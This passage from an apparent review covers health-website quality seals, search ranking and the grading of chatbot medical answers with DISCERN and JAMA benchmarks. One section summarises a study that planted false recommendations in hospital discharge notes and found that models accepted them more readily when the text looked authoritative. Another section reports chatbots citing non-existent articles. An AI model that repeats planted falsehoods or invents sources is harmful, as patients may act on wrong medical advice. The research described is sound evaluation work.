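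### Official backing in France

A French law of 13 August 2004 required the national health authority, HAS, to set up a certification procedure for health websites. In 2007, HAS chose HON to run it (Digital Health, *Health on Net chosen for French websites*, 2007). The head of the responsible committee said in HAS's *La lettre d'information de la Haute Autorité de santé* (2008) that the aim was to support online information, not to rein it in. Certification was voluntary, and publishers paid nothing because HAS and HON covered the cost between them.

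The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that 552 French sites had the seal after a year. Its article *Plus de 900 sites certifiés HON* (2009) put the number at 921 by the middle of the following September. So a free seal backed by a government agency attracted several hundred publishers a year.

It did not become part of French regulation. In September 2011, the government proposed removing a requirement for HAS certification from a clause on company websites in a drug-safety bill. Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 273* (2011) gives the reasons: HAS could certify only publishers based in France, certification was voluntary, and it did not cover a site's content. Certification had never covered content. France stopped the scheme in 2013 because of "other priorities", according to *Health On the Net's 20 Years of Transparent and Reliable Health Information* (Boyer, Appel and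 colleagues, 2016).

### Other schemes

HON's competitors differed mainly in how much they checked and who paid for it.

| Scheme | Start | What it did | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| HONcode | 1996 | Checked sites against eight principles | Geneva's government and grants, with fees from 2014 |
| Hi-Ethics | 2000 | Set rules for American commercial health sites | Members, at $6,000 each |
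| MedCERTAIN | 2000 | Planned four levels of labels, from self-description to health outcomes | European Union |
| URAC | 2001 | Inspected a company's documents and premises | Applicants, at $2,000 to $5,000 plus travel |
| European Commission criteria | 2002 | Gave member states non-binding guidance | Public money |
| PIF TICK | 2020 | Assesses how an organisation produces health information | Organisations that join |

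Hi-Ethics was a group of 15 companies, some of them direct competitors, which had to agree unanimously on every rule. Its stated aims included protecting its members' reputations. URAC, an American accreditation body for health care companies, checked that members kept the rules and required each applicant to set up its own quality committee. URAC's inspection was much more thorough than HON's, but few patient groups or individual doctors could have afforded it.

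MedCERTAIN was the most ambitious scheme. Eysenbach (2000), in *Thoughts concerning the BMJ editorial "Kitemarking the west wind"*, compared it to food labelling. A food label lists fat and salt and leaves shoppers to decide what matters. Similarly, at the first level, a site would describe its owners, funding and quality checks in a standard format that browsers and search engines could read. Volunteers would verify the description at the second level, experts would judge a sample of the content at the third, and the fourth would assess outcomes.

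But the labels were of little use until many publishers added them, and publishers had little reason to add them until browsers and search engines used them. *Seal of transparency heritage in the CISMeF quality-controlled health gateway* describes a successor project, MedCIRCLE, in which three established health gateways in France, Germany and Spain did the labelling. This avoided some of the difficulty, since the gateways already reviewed sites, but readers still had to visit the gateways.

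The European Commission's criteria, which HON had helped to write, covered much the same points as the HONcode. They left member states to decide what to do.

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a web address ending, .health, for approved providers only. Unlike a seal, it would have been visible in search results before readers clicked. ICANN, the body that oversees web addresses, rejected the proposal over concerns about giving one organisation a monopoly on verifying health information and doubts about how to enforce the rules after registration. A second WHO attempt also failed and .health is now a commercial business, according to Zielinski (2023) in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (7)*, so the ending no longer indicates quality.

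Britain's PIF TICK certifies the producer of health information. The Patient Information Forum, a membership organisation, checks whether the producer uses up-to-date evidence, involves patients and has a documented process for producing information. Assessors can't read everything, but a publisher that must have a second person check each page is more likely to catch an error like "ten spoonfuls" than one that only has to name the page's author. Few readers who see the mark will know what it certifies, which was also a problem for the HONcode.

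### Who paid for the checking

HON depended on public money from Geneva. In the early 2000s, the local health ministry decided not to renew its contract, according to California Healthline's *Health on the Net Foundation Loses Financial Backer*. HON considered charging websites but worried that this could "introduce bias". It kept certification free until 2014, when it introduced annual fees ranging from 50 euros for non-profit sites to 325 euros for prominent commercial ones.

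The fees were small for the amount of work. Boyer and colleagues put the average annual recheck at an hour and a half. Rechecking 7,400 sites would therefore take 11,100 hours a year, or full-time work for six or seven people, not counting reviews of new applicants. A fee of 50 euros works out at about 33 euros an hour, which probably did not cover a trained reviewer in Geneva, let alone computers and complaint handling.

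By 2016, HON had asked half of its certified sites to pay, and 32% of those had done so, though some of the others may have paid later. If about 7,400 sites still had the seal, that was roughly 1,200 payments, worth between 59,000 and 385,000 euros a year depending on the mix of charities and companies.

This also casts doubt on how much publishers valued the seal. In an early survey of French publishers, 92% reported a gain in credibility, but they were getting the seal for free.

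HON tried to reduce the work with software. *Accessing Reliable Health Information on the Web*, by Boyer, Gaudinat and colleagues, reports that finding the relevant passages on a site took about a quarter of a reviewer's time, so even perfect software for that step would have saved no more than that. The programs could recognise text that looked like a privacy policy, but a person still had to decide whether the policy met the standard. HON also asked volunteers on a crowdsourcing site to assess websites against the eight principles, without success.

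Eysenbach answered the objection that certifiers can't keep up with changing pages. He argued that a doctor can recommend the BMJ without having read next week's issue, because the recommendation rests on how the journal works, and that a certifier can likewise vouch for a publisher's methods and sample its output. The argument is sound within limits, and PIF TICK works on this principle. But the BMJ's editors check what goes into every issue, whereas the HONcode only required a site to disclose certain things about itself, so its certification gave much less reason to trust next week's page.

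### Weak sanctions and low recognition

Certification was voluntary, so it missed the sites that worried doctors most. Risk and Dzenowagis pointed out that reputable publishers could meet most of the criteria with little trouble, while sellers of fraudulent cures would not take part. HON could not fine anyone or take a page down, and withdrawing its seal hurt a site only if the site had wanted the seal and its readers would miss it.

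Some promises were also hard for outsiders to check. *Evidence-based Patient Choice and Consumer health informatics in the Internet age* (Eysenbach and Jadad, 2001) noted that a reader cannot verify that a site keeps personal data confidential or has named all its funders. HON's reviewers had much the same difficulty, since they worked mostly from what the site showed them. They did become stricter about what they could see, rejecting 7.5% of applicants at first inspection in 2010 and about 20% by 2016.

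Evidence on whether people recognised the HONcode seal is mixed. In a 2010 survey for the French medical council, 26% of respondents said they were aware of HONcode certification when browsing. That is quite high, but the seal was official only in France, and people may say they recognise a logo when an interviewer names it. HON also reported that 12,000 users a day opened its certificates. Across 7,400 sites, that would be fewer than two a day per site, which fits the Heidelberg study, where nobody clicked on the logo.

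HON conceded in its 2017 review that it seemed to have less direct effect on readers than on webmasters. In its closing notice, which Cherian posted to a health information forum (*Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'*, 2023), HON said only that "it is no longer possible to maintain it". The forum's moderator, a long-standing supporter, thought only a tiny minority of users had ever known about the code.

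Lack of money is the most likely immediate cause of the closure, though HON never said so. Low recognition probably made money harder to raise. Publishers have little reason to pay for a logo that readers don't notice, and for the same reason the French government, which had already lost interest, was unlikely to return.

### Do seals attract the wrong sites?

A seal can be worse than useless if untrustworthy sites are the most eager to get it. Economists call this adverse selection. The usual example is insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often the most likely to claim.

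Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested the idea on TRUSTe, a privacy seal that large commercial sites such as eBay displayed. Edelman took about half a million popular websites and used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites, gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

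Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe certificate, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4%. Among sites without one, the figure was 2.5%. Edelman shows from Bayes' rule that a seal should raise a reader's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to indicate that a site is trustworthy, trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have its seal. The association remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

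Edelman blamed lax checking and how TRUSTe made money. The company charged up to $7,999 a year, and it earned a fee only when it approved a site. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, and said that some of the worst examples had left the programme. The objection about privacy is fair, since a site can send hundreds of emails without breaking its own privacy policy. But a shopper who sees a seal marked "TRUSTe" probably expects protection from spyware too.

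A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman took this as evidence that careful vetting works. The numbers are too small to be sure, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimate was in the opposite direction, though not significantly. Careful vetting also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

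The HONcode probably didn't have the same problem. HON took no fees from sites until 2014, so for most of its history it had no financial reason to approve a bad one. The most worrying evidence is a 1999 study that Eysenbach cited in the debate with HON. It found that sites in HON's search engine gave their authors, dates, references and sponsors less often than sites chosen at random from AltaVista, though that was before HON tightened its procedures. Among the pages on children's fever studied in 2002, those with the HON logo tended to be more accurate.

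HON lost some good publishers because its standard was low. The independent French drug journal Prescrire (2016) wrote that it had let its certificate lapse in November 2010 because sites with opaque funding carried the same seal. It called the minimum requirements "low, too low". A publisher that exceeds the code's requirements gains nothing from a logo also given to sites that barely meet them.

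TRUSTe's customers kept paying thousands of dollars for its seal, while most of HON's would not pay fees of 325 euros or less. An online shop can show the seal to half its visitors and count the extra sales. A hospital or a patients' charity has no such sales to count, so it would have had trouble measuring the benefit even if the HONcode had reassured its readers.

### Did certification improve the publishers?

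HON's best defence is that a seal can improve a site even if readers don't notice it. An owner who wants the certificate has to add missing dates, name the funders and separate adverts from articles, which makes the site more transparent for every visitor. Ball (2016), a co-founder of HON, argued in *Twenty Years of Health On the Net* that certification gradually changes how publishers work.

The main evidence that certification improved sites is a 2008 French study that HON ran with HAS. Six to eight months after certification, 89% of sites met all eight principles, compared with 0.6% of similar French sites that had never applied. HON's own staff assessed the sites, and the gap is partly due to the requirement that sites meet all eight principles to be certified. Publishers who apply may also be more careful to begin with. Still, the gap is hard to explain without some real change, since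 very few sites seem to meet all eight principles by accident. The HONcode's method of sending sites a list of faults and waiting for corrections would produce this kind of improvement.

It is less clear how much the improvement helped patients. Certified sites disclosed more about themselves, and readers could find out who paid for a page. But most of the studies of real pages found only a weak link between such disclosures and accuracy, so adding them probably corrected few medical errors.

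The 89% also means about one site in nine fell short within months of getting its seal. Some of these failures may only reflect disagreement between reviewers, whose repeat assessments matched 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the principle.

### Google takes over the sorting

HON knew that readers started with a search engine, so it tried to get its labels into the results. From 2006 to 2009, it tagged certified pages for Google Co-op, an experimental service that let outside organisations label results by topic. Users ignored the labels and HON made no money from them, so it gave up. It also built its own search engine and a browser extension that marked certified sites in Google's results. Both reached few people, because readers had to know about them and care enough to switch search engines or install the extension.

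Google meanwhile developed its own way of judging health pages. It employs thousands of raters through contractors and published their full guidelines in 2015. The guidelines set a higher standard for pages that could affect a person's health, money or safety, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" pages. Raters consider the expertise, authority and trustworthiness of a page and its author, and look up what others say about the site. Under the guidelines, medical advice should come from people with suitable expertise and agree with established expert consensus. In 2022 Google added first-hand experience to the criteria, so a patient's account of living with a disease can rate highly too.

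Engineers use raters' marks to compare versions of the ranking system, not to change the ranking of individual pages. If raters prefer the results from a new version, Google may adopt it for everyone. The criteria resemble those of the old checklists, but raters apply them only to a sample of pages. Software then extends the judgement to the whole web by using signals that tend to go with good marks, such as links from other respected sites.

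Search ranking avoided most of HON's difficulties. Publishers didn't need to apply, software could revisit changed pages, adverts paid for the work, and readers benefited without noticing anything. The penalty was also much stronger than losing the HONcode logo, because a site that drops from the first page of results loses most of its visitors. A broad ranking change in August 2018 moved so many health sites up or down that people in the search trade named it the "Medic" update, although Google said it had not singled out health.

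Search companies also have conflicts of interest. They sell adverts next to their results, and *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that the adverts tended to be less safe than the ordinary results for the same search. Publishers also can't see exactly why their pages have fallen in the rankings, and they don't get a list of faults to correct like the one HON provided.

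There is good evidence that the order of search results matters. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 people whether various treatments worked (*The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions about the Efficacy of Medical Treatments*, 2017). Without a search, 43% of their answers were right, compared with 65% when the researchers weighted the results towards correct pages and 23% when they weighted them towards incorrect ones. No trial of a health seal has shown an effect close to this size.

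It is harder to tell whether Google's changes improved its results. Links were already a fair guide to accuracy on some topics before those changes. Outsiders can't run the same search through the old and new rankings, and the web has changed since 2015. Most large health publishers now employ medical reviewers, partly to rank well on Google. This may be the same kind of improvement that HON claimed for its seal.

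### From ranking pages to labelling and writing them

In 2015 Google also began showing panels of medical facts beside its results. A search for a common condition brought up its symptoms and treatments. Doctors at Google and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had checked these facts. HON never attempted this kind of content review. It was practical for Google because one panel served everyone who searched for that condition.

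YouTube, which Google owns, returned to labelling sources. It supported a project at the US National Academy of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to work out which sources deserve a label. *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (Kington, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a credible source should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. YouTube used these principles to choose the channels whose videos carry a panel describing the source, such as an accredited hospital. It also put these channels' videos in a separate row at the top of the results for some health searches.

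The panel describes the channel, and nobody checks each video before it appears, so a hospital's mistake gets the same label as its good advice. The row at the top is probably more useful because it changes what people see first. There is little evidence that either one leads viewers to make better health decisions.

In 2024 Google also launched AI Overviews in the United States, which are summaries that a language model writes from some of the search results and that appear above them. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation, *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm with misleading health advice*, in which health charities and doctors found serious errors. One summary included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Patients often need these foods to keep up their weight, and those who lose too much may not be well enough for treatment.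 Another summary listed a smear test as a test for vaginal cancer, although it screens for cervical cancer. A third gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age or sex, which could lead someone with liver disease to think their results were fine.

Google said that most of its summaries were accurate and that some of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. It later removed the summaries for some of the liver questions, but slightly reworded questions still brought them up. One charity got different summaries when it repeated the same search.

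The investigation looked for errors, so it can't show how common they are, but it does show that good ranking alone doesn't make a summary safe. A model can draw on a reputable hospital's page and still leave out the sentence about age, or apply advice for one group of patients to another. Readers could once compare several pages from the list, but many now stop at the summary. The reputable names in its links may reassure them about a sentence that isn't in any of those sources.

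## What do the old checklists measure when they are applied to chatbots?

The first studies to grade chatbot answers with DISCERN appeared in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch, and there are now dozens. They are easy to run. A team types common patient questions into a chatbot, two or three doctors fill in the questionnaire, and an online calculator supplies a reading level. But DISCERN's designers wrote it for leaflets, and the JAMA editors wrote their criteria for websites, so the same score may mean something different for a chatbot's answer than for a hospital's web page.

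### The scores so far

*Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) combined 42 studies that used DISCERN and also measured readability. The studies ran 86 tests, each of one chatbot on one set of questions. In 49 tests (57%), the answers scored "good" or better, which means at least 51 points out of 80 on the bands Whittaker and Sun used. Only ten sets of answers (12%) were easier to read than college level, and none was as easy as the sixth-grade level that American guidance recommends for patients.

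The 57% doesn't estimate how good chatbots are now, because about a third of the tests used ChatGPT 3 or 3.5, which are long out of date, and scores were already rising slightly with newer and stronger models. It is also not a very reliable estimate for the old chatbots. None of the studies reported training raters to use DISCERN, although DISCERN's developers recommend it. Three-quarters didn't say how they handled the chat history, so earlier questions may have shaped later answers. Almost all asked each question only once. Whittaker and Sun rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every study.

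Raters could also disagree widely. In one study with patients, dental students and orthodontists as raters, scores for the same answers differed by up to 60 points on a scale that spans 64. The number of raters also seemed to matter. Tests with three or more raters averaged 55.1 points, which counts as good, while those with one or two averaged 50.8, which counts as fair.

The scores are no easier to interpret for newer models. In *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, Polat, Koncalıoğlu and colleagues (2026) had four orthopaedic surgeons grade answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and a DeepSeek model to 17 questions about a common type of knee pain. The four models' median scores fell between 53.5 and 55.3. GPT-5 scored significantly lower when the team used the mean of the surgeons' marks, but not when it used the median.

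The surgeons' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.73 for GPT-5's answers to −0.30 for Grok 4's. By contrast, *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of cancer operations, reports 0.95 among three clinicians.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the statistic compares the differences between answers with the disagreements between raters. Polat and colleagues calculated it separately for each chatbot. One chatbot's answers tend to score much the same, so even small disagreements between surgeons outweighed the differences between answers. The cancer study pooled four chatbots whose averages ran from 47.1 to 72.3, which made the differences easy to see. So doctors using DISCERN may be able to tell which chatbot writes fuller answers, but not which of its answers is bad.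 A patient who has already picked a chatbot needs to know the latter.

### Twenty items, one at a time

DISCERN's 16 questions and the four JAMA benchmarks hold up very unevenly.

| Item | What a mark shows about a chatbot's answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN 1, clear aims | The user set the aim, so the model only has to repeat it | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 2, aims achieved | Whether the reply dealt with everything the user asked | Still informs |
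| DISCERN 3, relevance | Whether the advice suits this user, if the rater has the whole conversation | Still informs |
| DISCERN 4, sources | That there are references, not that they are real or support the text | Informs if someone opens them |
| DISCERN 5, dates | The age of the sources, if there are any | Loses its meaning without sources |
| DISCERN 6, balance | Whether the reply pushes one option | Still informs |
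| DISCERN 7, further help | The name of an organisation or website | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 8, uncertainty | A caveat, which may be routine | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 9, how treatments work | An explanation, right or wrong | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 10, benefits | At least one benefit per treatment | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 11, risks | At least one risk per treatment, not necessarily the worst | A prompt can supply it |
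| DISCERN 12, no treatment | A sentence on what happens without treatment | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 13, quality of life | A mention of daily life | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 14, choice | A statement that other treatments exist | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 15, shared decisions | Points to raise with a doctor | A prompt can supply it |
| DISCERN 16, overall rating | The rater's own opinion | Still informs if the rater is an expert |
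| JAMA authorship | The company's name, the same on every reply | Loses its meaning |
| JAMA attribution | The same as DISCERN 4 | Informs if someone opens the sources |
| JAMA disclosure | Who owns and funds the product | Loses its meaning for a single reply |
| JAMA currency | When the words appeared, not how old the knowledge is | Loses its meaning |

The JAMA benchmarks work least well on chatbots. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, July 2026) compared 75 websites about type 2 diabetes with four leaflets written by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The websites averaged 2.74 JAMA points out of 4, and every leaflet scored 0. DISCERN scores were similar, at 42.6 points for the websites and 43.9 for the leaflets. The researchers attributed the zeros to a "structural mismatch" between the benchmarks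 and AI-generated text, but added that readers of the leaflets do lose a way of checking what they read.

A developer could quickly turn the zeros into 4 out of 4 by adding a footer to every reply with the company's name, its sources of funding, today's date and a few links. Even a reply that wrongly recommended aspirin for a feverish child would get full marks. Most of the footer would be the same every time, so the score would not help users decide which replies to trust.

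DISCERN's questions about treatment are still somewhat useful, mainly when the mark is low. If a chatbot never mentioned the risks of a drug, the patient is missing something important. A high mark is weaker evidence of quality for a chatbot than it was for a leaflet. A leaflet writer who listed a benefit and a risk for each of five treatments had probably read about all five, so the mark was also a sign of care. A chatbot will produce a paragraph under every heading it is given, whether or not it has the facts right. A user or developer could very likely raise a DISCERN score substantially just by listing the questions in the prompt.

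The treatment questions are also meant for complete publications. A sensible reply to "What is this condition?" doesn't need to cover the risks of every treatment, and neither does a reply that sends a feverish newborn to hospital. *Evaluation of large language model-generated medical information on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a 2025 study of answers about a lung disease, avoided this problem by applying DISCERN only to questions about treatment. Polat and colleagues applied it to every answer separately.

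### What happens to the source questions

Researchers have noticed that the questions about sources fit chatbots badly, and have dealt with them in at least four ways.

Some studies used the checklists unchanged. In *Assessment of Quality and Readability of Information Provided by ChatGPT*, a 2024 study of answers about knee ligament injuries, ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 consistently scored poorly on questions 4 and 5 of the checklist because they gave no sources.

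Other graders seem to have been more lenient. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, a May 2026 study, graded advice from ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about fasting with chronic kidney disease. The question on dates got the lowest marks, at 2.9 and 3.0 out of 5, and the question on sources got 3.8 and 3.9. The study attributes these marks to missing explicit citations and the chatbots' inability to state how recent their knowledge was. But under the DISCERN handbook, a text with no sources or dates should get a 1.

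*Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* changed what the checklist's questions about sources measured. The researchers had not asked the models for references, so they scored these questions on how accurate and authoritative the content was compared with a guideline. This is arguably a better thing to measure, but the scores are still labelled as ratings of sources when they rate content.

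Other teams dropped the questions. In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues (2025) removed questions 4, 5 and 7 because chatbots didn't routinely provide references. They then graded what four chatbots wrote about heart damage from chemotherapy, reported an average score of 4.2 out of 5, and called the material "high quality".

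ChatGPT's average of 4.2 depends heavily on which questions the team kept. Its marks on the 12 they kept add up to 50. If the team had also kept the three they dropped and given each a 1, the average would have been 53 ÷ 15, or 3.5. The average also hides a serious gap, because all four chatbots got the lowest possible mark for describing the risks of each treatment.

Each of these changes is defensible, but a DISCERN score for a chatbot can now mean several things, so comparing it with a score for a website from 2005 is mostly guesswork.

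### The wrong dose again

Suppose a chatbot generated the text of the invented fever page, including the "ten 5 ml spoonfuls" of paracetamol, but gave no paediatrician's name, date or references. The JAMA score would drop from 3 to 0 for both this text and the version with the right dose, so the benchmarks still would not detect the overdose.

Somebody has to check the content to find errors like this. In *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, Qin, Shao and colleagues (2026) put 108 questions about heart failure to four chatbots in August 2025 and scored the 432 answers with a 12-question DISCERN and with EQIP. Two reviewers then compared every answer with an American guideline and other clinical evidence. They found a clinically misleading statement in 40 answers (9%) but considered none of these statements highly dangerous.

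| Chatbot | Web search | DISCERN average, management questions (out of 5) | Answers with a misleading statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | 4.36 | 6 of 108 |
| ChatGPT | No | 3.88 | 8 of 108 |
| Copilot | Yes | 4.12 | 10 of 108 |
| Perplexity | Yes | 3.78 | 16 of 108 |

The chatbots that scored best and worst on DISCERN were also the most and least accurate, so the scores had some use for choosing between products. The middle two ranked in the opposite order on accuracy, and four chatbots are too few to establish a pattern.

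### Reading level on request

Poor readability is the most common complaint in these studies, and the easiest to fix. Whittaker and Sun took six questions whose published answers had an average Flesch score of 23, which is postgraduate level. ChatGPT-4o's answers to the same questions averaged 28. When they added a sentence asking for a sixth-grade reading level, the average rose to 75, although most of the answers were at seventh-grade level.

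A chatbot's reading level depends on the request, whereas a web page has a single level set by its author. The diabetes leaflets came out at about eighth-grade level, the same as the websites, probably because Srinivasan and colleagues had asked for a patient leaflet. A score measured without such a request is a poor reason to call a chatbot unsuitable for patients. It does show what patients get by default, and most probably don't think to ask for simpler language.

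Whittaker and Sun didn't check whether the simpler answers left anything out. In an earlier study they describe, adding "in simple terms" to the prompt raised the Flesch score from 39 to 55, while the DISCERN score fell from 36 to 32. That loss is small, but it comes from only one study.

Readability scores are also less reliable than they look. Qin and colleagues ran the same answers through two online calculators that use SMOG, a formula that estimates the school grade a reader needs. For ChatGPT's answers to basic questions, one calculator gave grade 8.2 and the other 15.3. The chatbot ranked hardest to read also changed, from Perplexity on the first calculator to Copilot on the second. The calculators divide text into sentences and count syllables differently, and chatbots make this worse by using many bullet points without full stops to mark where sentences end.

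Human raters can contradict the readability formulas. Stephenson-Moe and colleagues also used PEMAT, and agreed that all four chatbots wrote in everyday language. But the same text had an average Flesch score of 20, which is supposed to mean that readers need a university degree to understand it.

### Does the source support the sentence?

Attribution is the JAMA benchmark most worth keeping, but it now takes more work to check. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, divide it into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision the person has to make. The old checklists checked little more than whether a page gave its sources. That was a reasonable shortcut when a person had written the page, because people who cite a paper have usually at least seen it.

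A model can cite a reference that is unrelated to the sentence it's attached to. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes chatbots citing articles that don't exist, which makes an answer look more legitimate than one with no references.

Real links can mislead raters too. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a Google Gemini feature that let users double-check an answer. The feature highlighted a passage in green if Google Search found similar content, and gave a link. The linked page was not necessarily the answer's source, but a rater could easily have counted it as one.

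The most detailed recent test of whether sources support medical claims is by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, together with relevant sections of four American guidelines. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quote from the guidelines to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotes were genuine. Another model then judged whether the quotes alone were enough to support the whole claim. Seven of the 14 show the range of results:

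| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims the quotes fully supported | Supported after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

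A rater who only checked for references would have scored GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 equally, at about 98%, but reading the quotes would have shown that one was twice as well supported as the other.

Few of the failures were made up. Among 7,049 claims with genuine quotes, the judge found only two that the quotes contradicted. When a claim failed, the quote usually supported most of the sentence but not all of it. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should take 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote supported the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not starting at 12 weeks.

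When a model searched the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, it found most of that evidence (last column of the table), so the stronger models had largely read the right passages but quoted too little of them. Claude's long sentences were part of the problem because they contain more to support, but Claude also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Telling the models that quotes had to cover every point helped most of them somewhat.

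A missing detail still matters to readers, because timing and dose are what people look up. A genuine quote about paracetamol would make a sentence that also said "ten spoonfuls" somewhat more credible.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models under easy conditions. They wrote the questions from the guidelines and gave the models the right pages, whereas a chatbot that searches the web has to find its own. They cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of web sources, which found that at least half of the responses it tested were not fully supported. In the heart failure study, the two chatbots that searched the web made 26 of the 40 misleading statements. Those two may just have been weaker models, but searching did not keep them from making misleading statements. A claim can also match its source and still be wrong if the source is out of date.

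Citations can influence readers who never open them. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes effort, readers may treat a row of links as a signal to stop looking. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the Heidelberg study, where nobody opened an "about us" page.

Even experts' marks change when they can see the references. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on relative scales where the four average about zero. OpenEvidence scored 26.2 for verifiability with the citations hidden and 59.7 with them shown. Its accuracy score also rose, from 24.7 to 35.7, although the margins of error overlap. The experts may have used the references to confirm the answers, or a good list of references may simply have impressed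 them.

### Errors in an official style

Models can also be misled by a source that looks respectable. *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2026, The Lancet Digital Health) tested whether models would accept false medical claims placed in different kinds of text. For one kind, the researchers added a single invented recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. In an example from HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk".

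The study covered 20 models, and mistakes in discharge notes fooled them more often than mistakes in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* puts the number of prompts at more than 3.4 million. (Mount Sinai, where the researchers work, gives lower figures in its own announcement, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, with nine models and over a million prompts.)

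The researchers also rephrased the false claims using common fallacies. Most of these made the models less likely to accept the claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it. Larger models tended to resist false claims better. In a statement quoted by HealthExec, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that what matters to these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

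It's reasonable for a model to trust a discharge note over a social media post, as doctors and patients do, because the note is usually more reliable. But this gives the model the same weakness as the JAMA benchmarks, which is that it can miss errors from sources with good credentials. The researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often a chatbot goes wrong on an ordinary question. The results matter more now that people can connect their medical records to ChatGPT, because a record may contain a mistake written in standard medical language.

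### Can a chatbot fill in the DISCERN form?

If models could apply DISCERN reliably, researchers could grade thousands of pages or answers without paying doctors. Before chatbots, *AutoDiscern* (2019) trained a neural network to answer a short version of the questionnaire. It averaged 0.75 across the questions on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for an older method. In 2023, *ChatGPT's Ability to Assess Quality and Readability of Online Medical Information* compared ChatGPT with three human reviewers on nine texts. ChatGPT's marks differed significantly from the reviewers' on six of the 16 questions and were higher on five of those.

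Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one of them, Blackman et al. (2026) took 42 web pages that other researchers had already scored and had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3) score them again, using four styles of prompt. Agreement with the human scores was weak to moderate, and the models scored poor pages too high and good pages too low. When the models scored nine of the pages ten times each, the highest and lowest totals for a page differed by 17.5 points on average and by as much as 43. A DISCERN band is about 12 points wide, so the same page could be rated fair on one run and excellent on the next.

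In *Artificial intelligence vs. human evaluation of anesthesia education videos* (Frontiers in Medicine, 2026), Taskin and Yilmaz Ak had ChatGPT-5 score 40 YouTube videos. Its scores correlated with those of two anaesthetists at 0.90 on DISCERN and 0.77 on the JAMA benchmarks.

Part of the difference comes from the human scores. In Taskin and Yilmaz Ak's study, two experienced colleagues agreed on definitions beforehand and graded one kind of video. Blackman et al. took their human scores from many published studies, whose raters had never met and may have read the questions differently, so no model could match all of them closely. A model that can't predict the human score also does best by staying near the average, which would produce the narrow range of scores that Blackman et al. found.

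But inconsistent human scoring can't fully explain the disagreement between ChatGPT and the doctors. The three doctors who graded the diabetes websites ranked them very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9 between their scores. ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the doctors' average, and they were also higher, averaging 58.5 points compared with the doctors' 42.6.

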